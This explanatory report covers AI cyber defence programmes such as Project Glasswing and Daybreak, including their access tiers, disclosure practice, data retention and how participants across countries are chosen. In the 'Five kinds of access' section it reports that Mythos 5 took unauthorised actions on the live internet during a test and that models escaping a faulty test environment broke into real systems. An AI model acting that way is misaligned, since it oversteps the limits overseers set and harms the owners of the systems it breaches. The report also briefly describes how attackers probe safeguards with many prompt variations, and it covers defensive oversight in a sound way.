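# Cross-border participation in AI cyber defence programmes: access, disclosure and information sharing

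## What AI cyber defence programmes do and why they cross borders

In an AI cyber defence programme, an AI developer gives selected organisations a model that can find flaws in software, for defensive use. The best-documented example is Project Glasswing, which the US company Anthropic started in April 2026. Its US competitor OpenAI runs similar programmes under the name Daybreak. Participants include software companies, banks, utilities and governments. They use the models to look for flaws in software they make or depend on, and increasingly to write the fixes.

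### From discovery to repair

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. Most vulnerabilities start as ordinary programming mistakes, and some go undetected for decades. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it. Anthropic's model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many other programs use to handle video. Automated testing tools had reached the line of code containing the flaw five million times without detecting it.

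Discovery produces a finding, which is a report by the model or its user that a particular vulnerability exists, with any supporting evidence. Models make mistakes, so somebody has to confirm the finding before anyone spends time on a repair. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) describes the routine for open-source programs, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists, and then writes a detailed report to the program's maintainers, the people who look after it. For a commercial product, the report goes to the vendor, the company that makes and supports it.

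The maintainer or vendor writes a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and publishes it, often with a public advisory. Operators, the organisations that run the affected systems, then have to install it. Until they do, their systems remain vulnerable and may be less safe than before, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new and see where the flaw was.

Most of the industry follows a custom called coordinated disclosure, in which people who can repair a flaw learn of it first and the public learns of it later, on an agreed timetable. The usual limit is 90 days from discovery, or about 45 days from the patch if the patch arrives early. Until then, those who know about the flaw keep it confidential under an embargo. For many of its early findings, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the details, so that it can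 later prove what it knew without revealing those details now.

Attackers can therefore exploit the flaw during two periods. Between discovery and patch, only a few people know of it, but somebody else with a capable model could find it independently. Between patch and installation, the flaw is public and still present on every machine that has not been updated. Models shorten the time an attacker needs in both periods. They have helped less the people who confirm flaws, repair them and install the patches. Most of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by late May 2026 still had no patch, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

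### Why a finding serves both defence and attack

An engineer repairing a flaw and an attacker exploiting it both need to know which code is wrong, what input triggers the error and what happens next. The best proof that a flaw is serious is a working exploit, meaning code or a procedure that uses the flaw to do something the system's owner did not allow. An attacker can use that same exploit. For example, Anthropic's model built an exploit for wolfSSL, an open-source library that billions of devices use to encrypt their communications. Before the maintainers patched the flaw, an attacker with this exploit could have forged certificates, the digital credentials that browsers use to recognise websites, and run a convincing copy of a bank's site.

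This is also why developers have trouble telling a model to refuse harmful requests. A request to test whether a flaw is real looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or a defender. Anthropic conceded in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release. The alternative was to choose who could use the model rather than police every request.

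People working on the problem disagree about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Anthropic hopes defenders will gain a lasting advantage, since software makers can use AI models to remove flaws before a product ships. In September, Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported an argument by Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Events in the autumn gave each view some support. In early November the NCSC's chief executive said that vendors were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update and that Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, had received more than a thousand patches in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in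 cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

Three weeks later the agency did report "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. But Martin (2026) explained in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were relying on familiar weaknesses, with cheap open models or illegally resold access. This suggests that the immediate danger comes less from secret new flaws than from old ones that operators have not fixed, and a programme that only finds more flaws does little about the old ones.

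### The growth of Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the project on 7 April 2026 with eleven named partners, all headquartered in the United States: Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, which brought the first group to about 50. The group received access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic had decided not to release to the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

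Anthropic asked partners to search their own systems and the open-source programs they rely on. It expected them to look for flaws in source code, test finished programs without seeing the code, secure individual devices and carry out penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on a system with its owner's permission. Partners were to share information and good practice with each other "to the extent they're able", and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. It set aside up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, whose volunteers would receive many of the reports of flaws.

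By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. Several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had with an older Anthropic model two versions earlier. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high or critical. The overall total is harder to assess because Anthropic withheld the details of most findings to avoid exposing users, so outsiders had to take the partners' counts largely on trust.

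Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026) noted that large technology and security companies had dominated the first group of partners. On 2 June Anthropic added approximately 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, extending the programme to power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which had barely been represented before. Many of the new partners were vendors whose code other organisations and governments use. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on the code of most partners could affect more than 100 million people. Most countries have fewer people than that, so an attack on that scale against a partner based in one of them would also affect people abroad.

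In June the US government issued a directive to suspend all access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the programme kept expanding. Anthropic later added a fund of $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, which it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. On 6 October the company folded Project Glasswing into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access, which Anthropic reserves for high-risk testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers.

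### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) sets out the premise of its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which is that advanced capabilities should reach defenders broadly, with more access for those who earn more trust. Early on, in April 2026, the company was extending the programme from a limited group to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*). The programme is now called Daybreak, a name that also covers a suite of tools that scan code and prepare patches. Individuals, companies and governments can apply for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, in which certain models refuse security work less often. Daybreak Red is for approved organisations that do advanced testing and vulnerability research, and some of OpenAI's specialised cyber models require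 further approval. Users in both tiers may examine only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not pass their access to customers. A company that wants to sell a service built on the models must use a separate partner programme.

### What the models could do by December 2026

The most recent public measurement comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. It covers tests of OpenAI models against Zero Energy, a cyber range, or simulated company network for practising attacks. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path for the model to discover. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC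 reviewed the design.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, without human help. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168; the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before. In April, AISI saw the leading model at the time, Mythos Preview, complete an attack on a smaller, weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts.

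AISI considers that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can produce working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human intervention, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

Conditions in the test favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out. Members of the public who use the same model face refusals that the testers did not. For organisations with Daybreak Red approval, OpenAI reduces GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals but does not remove them all. Approval therefore determines who comes closest to what AISI measured.

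How long the chosen users will keep their lead is uncertain. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. In AISI's 2025 tests of cyber skills, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a developer's permission, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models. The gap has since narrowed, though AISI cautions that open-weight models may not match the most recent jumps in capability as quickly. If they do, early access gives participants only months to find and fix vulnerabilities.

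### One flaw in several countries

Suppose a water company in Portugal controls its pumps with equipment from a German vendor. The equipment contains an open-source library whose maintainer lives in Canada. A bank in Japan, searching its own software with an American model, finds a flaw in that library but does not know that the flaw also puts the Portuguese water supply at risk. The maintainer can write a patch but cannot install it in Portugal. The German vendor has to build the patch into its product and test it, and the water company has to find a time when the pumps can stop. Each of the five countries has its own competent authorities, the public bodies responsible for cyber security under its law, and none of them can give orders to everyone involved.

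The example is invented, but each part of it is common in practice. Software makers routinely reuse each other's code, and a library such as wolfSSL runs in billions of devices around the world. In November, Geller reported a similar problem in internet-connected devices, with consequences for critical infrastructure (*AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, 2026). Most of the organisations that joined Project Glasswing in June provide critical infrastructure in many countries beyond those where they are based.

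This leads to four decisions, which different people make in different places. The first is who may search. In practice two US companies decide this, hence the title of Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and Anthropic reviews applications for its highest tier in collaboration with the US government. The second is who hears of a finding. In the example, the bank could tell only the maintainer, or also the vendor, the water company and one or more governments. The third is how long to keep the finding secret. Those who hear of it may want a few weeks of secrecy while the maintainer works on a patch, or much longer if an intelligence service would rather use the flaw than see it repaired. The fourth is who does the repair. In the example, an engineer in Portugal eventually has to stop the pumps and install the update.

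## Forms of participation: using the model, receiving its results, testing it

News reports often say that an organisation has "access" to a model such as Mythos, but the word can mean at least five different things. An engineer who types instructions to the model has access, and so, in a looser sense, does a company that only receives a list of suggested repairs. The two differ greatly in what they can learn, what harm they could do and how much they must reveal about their own systems.

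### Five kinds of access

Participants with direct access instruct the model themselves. The first Glasswing partners had direct access, so their engineers decided what Mythos Preview should examine and what to ask it next. Participants with this access can learn almost anything the model can work out about their own software or other people's, including how to turn a flaw into an exploit. Developers therefore require them to prove their identity, describe their security work and protect their accounts, and by default keep a copy of the prompts and replies.

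A participant with output-only access receives a defined type of output from the model, such as a suggested patch, but cannot instruct the model. Claude Security, an Anthropic service that scans a company's code, works this way. The customer has to show Anthropic the code, and learns about flaws in it. The customer could use that knowledge against anyone else who runs the same code, but cannot ask the model to write the attack.

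An organisation can also have someone else scan its software, without using the model itself. *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (Anthropic, 2026) announces the launch of OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects regular free scans by Anthropic's strongest models. These projects reveal nothing new, since their code is already public. A company with private code has to give whoever runs the scan access to it, and learns only what that person reports. The company has little opportunity for misuse, but the person running the scan has more, because they may know about unrepaired flaws in many clients' software.

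Some organisations only receive findings. OpenBSD's developers, for example, received Anthropic's report of the 27-year-old flaw. A recipient learns about a particular flaw and could use it to attack other users of the software until they install the patch. It need not reveal anything about its own systems, although an operator may have to tell the sender which products it runs in order to get relevant findings.

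Finally, a developer may let a government body test a model for dangers. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation so that they could test its cyber capabilities and safeguards. Evaluators learn about the model, but usually little about the software their own country depends on. They can work on simulated networks, so they do not have to expose real ones.

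Testing is the most dangerous form of access if something goes wrong, because evaluators often switch the safeguards off. Even a trustworthy evaluator can cause harm if it cannot contain the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test at AISI in which Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. In three other incidents, a mistake in an outside company's test environment let Anthropic's models reach the internet, where they broke into real computer systems.

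### Anthropic's changes of August 2026

In June, Claude Security ran on models that anyone could buy, and organisations that wanted Mythos had to join Project Glasswing. On 21 August, Anthropic switched Claude Security's scans to Mythos 5 for companies on its Enterprise plan. The customer connects a code repository, and the model reads the code, follows how data moves between files, and looks for places where an attacker could interfere. It then reviews its findings to remove false alarms.

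The customer receives a list of findings, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix. When engineers open a finding to fix it, they use whatever models the company already has, so the scan does not give anyone direct access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* warns that two scans of the same code can return different results. An empty list is therefore weak evidence that the code is safe.

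Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products. Customers use an interface made for one task while the model runs in the background. A repair tool, for example, might return a list of patches but offer no way to ask for an exploit.

Customers of Claude Security may scan only code that they own and have all the necessary rights to scan. The terms exclude other people's code, including open-source projects, unless the open-source code is part of the customer's own codebase. Anthropic's earlier terms for a research preview also let companies scan open-source projects that they maintained or actively contributed to.

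A human must review and approve every patch before anyone applies it, because a bad repair could stop a control system just as an attack could. Each review takes up the time of an engineer who understands the code.

The last change concerned direct access. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program already gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on Opus and Sonnet, two model lines the company sells to the public. In October, the company added Mythos, as promised, with the three new tiers.

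### Verified access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Verification affects what a model will do for a customer more than it affects which model the customer gets. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable, which anyone can buy, has extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work, including some legitimate work.

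OpenAI's safeguards have two layers. Automated filters screen requests, and the model itself is trained to refuse some of them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, and with Daybreak Blue, which removed the filters, it completed 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and available through Daybreak Red, completed 95%. Removing the filters therefore made far less difference than changing the training. Blue may help a team that investigates incidents or reviews code, but on this evidence it adds almost nothing for a team that needs to build a working attack.

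By early December the two companies offered these tiers:

| Tier | Who may apply | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Confirming flaws, analysing malware, responding to incidents |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | High-risk testing of critical systems |
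| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra; use of GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with further approval |

Anthropic includes its strongest model in every tier but varies what users may do with it. OpenAI generally reserves reduced refusals on its strongest models for the upper tier. An independent researcher with a passport and a paid Anthropic plan can now apply to use Mythos 5.2 for defence, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.

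The checks get stricter with each tier. For Defense Access, an organisation must confirm that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its software's keys at least every seven days. Red Team Access adds background checks, controls on network traffic and evidence of testing experience, such as professional certificates or a redacted report. No tier permits denial-of-service attacks, physical damage or the mass destruction of data. OpenAI requires individuals to register a physical security key, and organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber must connect from internet addresses on an approved list. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region.

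A participant that wants to use Anthropic's models on behalf of customers needs separate approval for each service. In a managed service, the participant's own staff use the model and the customer receives finished work. In a constrained product, customers use a tool built on the model but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. In October, Anthropic accepted applications only for managed services. By December it also accepted them for constrained products, but only at the Defense level. It does not yet allow products whose customers can write their own prompts. OpenAI's partners have similar arrangements. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) names Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike among the companies that may put OpenAI's models into security products and managed services.

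### Is output-only access safe to offer widely?

Anthropic defended its August changes by arguing that a malicious person who can receive only a patch or a security alert has far less scope to steer the model towards an attack than one with direct access. By this reasoning, a developer that provides only such results can worry less about who its users are and serve many more of them.

Anthropic's argument covers defenders in general, but it matters most for those abroad. A developer in San Francisco may find it hard to judge whether a small hospital supplier in another country is what it seems to be. If the supplier can receive only patches for its own code, a misjudgement does less harm. Anthropic already applies this reasoning in part, since its *Claude Security* confirms that customers can have Mythos scans without joining the Cyber Verification Program.

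The risk comes largely from users instructing the model, but the results are dangerous too. OpenAI's figures show how much a user can obtain from a model that no longer refuses. Each finding in Claude Security gives the file and line of the flaw, how an attacker would reach it, what conditions the attack needs and what damage it could do. A thief who obtained a company's list of open findings would not need Mythos to find those flaws. Anthropic also lets customers send findings automatically to other systems, such as the chat service Slack, and anyone who breaks into one of those systems may be able to read them.

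Limiting outputs to purely defensive ones is also difficult. Even a patch without an explanation shows where the flaw was, and withholding the explanation would give the engineer who has to approve the patch less to judge it by. A hostile customer could also give a finding to a different model and ask it for an exploit. OpenAI tests its own models on this task by giving them known vulnerabilities to turn into working attacks.

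Requiring customers to scan only their own code reduces the danger, because a company has little reason to attack itself. The requirement works less well for shared code, since customers may scan the open-source libraries in their codebase and could learn of a flaw that affects thousands of other organisations. It also depends partly on trust. To connect a repository outside GitHub, the most widely used host, the customer supplies the repository's address and an access token. These prove only that the customer can read the code, which someone with a stolen token could also do.

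Whether users need less vetting depends on who runs the service. When a security company sells a product built on Mythos, Anthropic can check that company instead of each customer. The seller must hold a tier of its own, get the product approved and name an officer responsible for it. This makes it easier for foreign customers to take part, but a foreign security firm that wants to serve them faces the same checks as any other applicant for direct access. The case for less vetting is strongest when a company scans private code that nobody else runs. For widely shared code, the developer still has reason to care who receives the findings.

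### What the developer can see

Output-only access can also create risks for the customer. Anthropic invites Claude Security customers to explain what the code alone cannot show, including how they deploy it, who can reach it and which risks they have decided to accept. They can also add system design documents. This information makes the findings more accurate, but for an electricity company it could also reveal the weak points of its network.

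Since 9 June, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs from Mythos-class models for at least 30 days. It then deletes them unless its *Covered Models* policy provides an exception, for a safety investigation or a legal duty to keep them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. By default no employee can read the stored material, but a small group of approved reviewers may do so when an automated system flags it. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. When customers use the models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud platform, the data stays with the cloud provider.

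Many companies in regulated industries found this hard to accept. In response, Anthropic designed an alternative with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the data stays in the customer's cloud account, and the customer can hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search the data for signs of misuse, but warnings go to the customer's staff. The arrangement was not yet available in early December, although some customers could already use Mythos without data retention. The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar option a month before Anthropic announced its own.

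Claude Security does not offer zero retention, so a company that receives only findings cannot prevent Anthropic from retaining its data, though a bank with direct access to the model may be able to. Customers who want to avoid the hosted service can use a separate Anthropic plugin, but it uses only the models already in their account. A company without approval for Mythos therefore has to choose between the strongest scan, through the hosted service, and tighter control of its code, through the plugin.

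Customers outside the United States may still face questions of jurisdiction even if they store the data in their own account. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask which jurisdictions can reach the underlying infrastructure, since a promise not to keep prompts does not resolve this.

### A water company and a national agency

Suppose the Portuguese water company from the earlier example buys a security service that runs Mythos. If the provider's staff use the model to scan the company's systems and send it a report, the company has no access to Mythos itself. If the company buys a tool that runs the model in the background and displays alerts, it has output-only access. An advertisement for either service could say "powered by Mythos".

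The difference affects what the company can check. It could not use Claude Security on its pump controllers, because the German vendor owns their code. A managed service provider could test the controllers from outside, because Anthropic allows providers to work on systems that the customer operates as well as on those it owns. But the water company would show the provider the layout of its network, and some of that information would reach Anthropic in the provider's prompts. The company could also apply for Defense Access, which Anthropic considers suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure, but it would need staff who know how to use the model.

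A national agency may be allowed to test the model but not to scan its country's electricity grid. Its staff have direct access, because they instruct the model themselves, but only for evaluation. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. An agency can use such tests to measure how quickly a model breaks into a simulated control network, and warn electricity companies about what to expect. It cannot learn whether an attacker could get into a particular substation, so it has no findings that the grid's engineers could act on. To produce such findings, it would need both the developer's permission to use the model on real systems and authority to test the grid, from its operator or from the law.

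## How participants are chosen among sectors and countries

For its first six months, Project Glasswing had no formal admissions process. Anthropic picked the members after discussions with the US government, and far more organisations wanted a place than got one. Axios reported in June that some had spent two months privately lobbying the company. Since October, Anthropic has taken open applications for its Cyber Verification Program, but it still decides who qualifies and for which tier.

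### Published and inferred criteria

The main published test for Glasswing was how much damage an attack on the applicant's code could do. Anthropic said a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic and estimated that, for most partners, it would affect more than 100 million people. It did not explain how it reached that estimate. A test on that scale suits software suppliers with many customers better than companies that serve a single country. Of the countries where journalists have placed Glasswing members, only the United States, India and Japan have more than 100 million inhabitants. An electricity company serving all of Germany would fall short of that figure unless the damage spread abroad, while a company that sells software to fifty electricity companies could easily exceed it.

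Anthropic has also published criteria based on applicants' work. After the June expansion, it planned to prioritise more providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source programs and safety testers.

Applicants must show that they can keep their access secure. For Red Team Access, the tier for penetration testers, Anthropic accepts a testing firm's full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, or a recent credit for discovering a catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work for a client. An infrastructure operator with its own testing team must supply its listing in a sector registry. Established firms in rich countries will find these checks easiest to pass. A competent team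 in a country with few certified testers, or no registry of operators, may struggle to prove its competence.

Anthropic has published only part of its policy on countries. It bars customers in certain places, including China, from using its products. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extends the ban to organisations anywhere that are controlled by owners in those places, and counts ownership of more than 50% as control. A European water company with a Chinese majority owner therefore cannot take part, even if many people depend on it.

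Beyond that ban, outsiders have had to infer which countries qualify. The trade publication ComplexDiscovery noted that the countries reported in June were mostly US allies and partner democracies, and that Anthropic had not described the expansion as open to all jurisdictions. This fits Anthropic's launch announcement, which called the problem a security priority for "democratic states" and argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. But the large software companies are concentrated in the same countries, so selecting participants by reach alone might have produced a similar list.

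In October Anthropic gave more detail in a help article about why it might refuse an applicant. It would consider the laws of the place where the organisation operates, and the risk that someone could divert the model's capabilities to another use or compel the organisation to hand over access. It would also be more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. In a later version of the article, Anthropic omits these reasons and advises unsuccessful applicants to reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. This advice is of little use to a company refused because of its own country's laws.

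The US government's only published role is in reviews for the highest tier, Specialized Access. Existing Glasswing members do not need new approval at that tier for current models. In its coverage of the June restrictions on Anthropic's models, the German broadcaster DW reported that the Trump administration had not revealed how it would vet organisations.

Commercial interest may also influence who is chosen, but the evidence is circumstantial and does not show that any participant was selected for being a good customer. Axios pointed out that selective access lets developers make money from models while keeping their hacking abilities from people who might misuse them. Once their free credits ended, Glasswing members were to pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced.

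### The known participants

Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Most of the known names come from the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*, which relies partly on anonymous sources. A few others have become public since. Hale's *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the telecoms company BT was the first British firm to join publicly, and Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) identified the industrial security firm Dragos as an early user.

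Hitachi, the best-documented Japanese participant, belongs to a different programme, Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program. The programme launched on 8 October and provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that already protect infrastructure for others. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, listed Hitachi among its eleven founding partners.

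| Headquarters | Participant | Sector | Source, all 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Microsoft, Apple, JPMorganChase and the other launch partners | Software, hardware, security, banking | Anthropic, April |
| United States | Okta, Intercontinental Exchange | Login software, stock exchanges | Financial Times, June |
| United States | Dragos | Industrial security | Constantin, June |
| United Kingdom | AISI | Government testing of AI | Financial Times, June |
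| United Kingdom | BT | Telecoms | Hale, June |
| South Korea | Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom | Electronics, memory chips, telecoms | Financial Times, June |
| Belgium | Euroclear, Swift | Securities settlement, payment messages | Financial Times, June |
| Belgium | NATO | Military alliance | Financial Times, June |
| Greece | ENISA | EU cybersecurity agency | Financial Times, June |
| Japan | Hitachi (infrastructure programme) | Industrial equipment | Sabin, October |
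| Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland | Country reported, no organisation named | Unknown | Financial Times, June |

The list of countries comes from one person familiar with the matter. Reports also conflict on when Okta joined. The Financial Times counted it among the June additions, but ComplexDiscovery noted an earlier report that it had been in the first group. The Financial Times named no electricity company, water company or hospital, so the names it gave do not show the range of sectors that Anthropic described. ENISA lost access after the US order in June, while Dragos and Cisco kept the preview version.

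The total of about 200 participants also dates from June. Anthropic does not appear to have published a count for the tiers that opened in October. Glasswing found more than 100,000 vulnerabilities between April and July, according to BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, a summary of a Reuters report. That total is not directly comparable with the May figure of 10,000, which covered only high and critical flaws. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but warns that reviews are taking longer because so many organisations have applied.

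### Who was left out

JPMorganChase had access to Mythos from the first day. Ten weeks later, on 16 June, no European bank had access, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). G7 leaders were by then discussing a scheme that might give some foreign companies access. Anthropic had already given access to Euroclear and Swift, which European banks rely on to settle trades and send payment instructions. That made sense if the aim was to protect as many people as possible through a few shared systems, but it didn't help protect the software that each bank had written for itself.

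Banks, regulators and governments outside the United States had asked for access or, failing that, a briefing on what Anthropic had found. Some regulators issued warnings anyway. *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an email that the regulator sent to banks' technology chiefs in April, about two months before the first reports that any Canadian organisation would get the model. The email became public under access-to-information rules.

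By October the regulators' questions had broadened. Constantin (2026) reported in *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* that regulators were asking banks about AI agents, Chinese-built models and plans for recovering from a cyberattack. Chinese models are also relevant to selection, because a bank that an American developer turns away can still download an open Chinese model.

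Lower-income countries had even less access. India is the only country on the Financial Times list that the World Bank does not class as high-income, and the list includes nowhere in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia. The list may be incomplete, since Anthropic spoke of "more than 15 countries" without naming them. In August ThaiCERT, Thailand's national response team, published *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*, which explained to local defenders what they could now apply for. They could not apply for direct access to Mythos until October, six months after the first American partners had started work.

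### Four ways to allocate a place

Access and engineers' time are still scarce, even with open applications. Specialized Access allows each organisation no more than 25 users, and an engineer whom Anthropic sends to a power company cannot work at a water company the same day. Anthropic has to ration both, and there are at least four defensible principles for doing so.

A programme that selects for greatest reach gives places to the applicants whose software the most people depend on. A software vendor's patch can protect millions of households in dozens of countries, while a utility's engineers protect only that utility's customers. In April Anthropic had about 50 places and expected rivals to catch up soon, so it could not have protected many people by admitting hospitals individually.

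Choosing participants by greatest need means first considering what applicants can do without help. Google and Microsoft employ some of the world's best security researchers and would have found many of their flaws eventually, while a rural water company may employ nobody to look for flaws. Anthropic acknowledged in October that people who defend infrastructure and open-source software face severe shortages of resources. An hour of access to the model may therefore help them more than it would help a large technology company. Need can also refer to the harm that a failure would cause, since patients can die when a hospital's systems fail.

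A developer that mainly wants to prevent leaks looks for applicants who are least likely to lose their access, misuse it or surrender it to a government. A leak from a small organisation can do as much damage as one from a large organisation, because a thief who steals a clinic's login may get the same model as one who steals a bank's. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the US research institute IAPS, describes Glasswing as a differential access programme, which gives a strong capability to selected users first. If the developer admits one unsuitable applicant, all the other users could lose their head start.

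Dividing places fairly among states would give every country some, whatever the size of its software industry. People in countries without a participant face the same attackers and had no say in the selection. They also depend on software, such as a national tax system, that foreign participants have little reason to examine. A government that cannot get American models also has a reason to buy or build others that American developers would not control.

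Suppose one place is left in a programme and three organisations want it. A global vendor makes control equipment for utilities that serve 150 million people. A national grid company supplies 30 million people, wrote much of its own control software, and is based in a country with no participant yet. A small hospital network treats 400,000 patients and has two IT staff.

The vendor is the strongest candidate on reach, the hospital network on need, and the grid company on fair distribution of places. The risk of leakage is harder to judge. The vendor probably has the best security certifications, but the grid company is the safer choice if some of the vendor's engineers work in a country whose government could compel them to hand over access.

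Even if reach is the only criterion, the number of people an applicant serves should be multiplied by the share of serious flaws it would miss without the model, and then by the share of affected systems that are repaired. Suppose the grid company serves 30 million people, would miss 60% of its serious flaws and repairs 90% of its systems. Its score is 30 million × 0.6 × 0.9, or 16.2 million. If the vendor serves 150 million people and would miss 20% of its serious flaws, its score is 150 million × 0.2, or 30 million, multiplied by the share of its equipment that customers patch. That gives 24 million if customers patch 80% of the equipment and 9 million if they patch 30%. The two applicants have equal scores if customers patch 54%.

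These figures are invented, but they show that a vendor's claim to a place depends heavily on what its customers do afterwards. The hospital network cannot win a place on this score. If it would miss 90% of its flaws and could repair half its systems, it would score 180,000. Its case depends on how much patients would suffer, or on the view that the least protected should come first regardless of score. But its two overworked technicians would have little time to use the model, so a managed service might suit it better.

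### Does admitting vendors protect their customers?

Anthropic's preference for vendors makes sense only if the benefits reach the vendors' customers. They often do when a shared product updates itself. When Mozilla repaired Firefox with the help of Mythos Preview, anyone in any country who installed the new version got all the fixes. Those users did not have to join a programme or be vetted by Anthropic.

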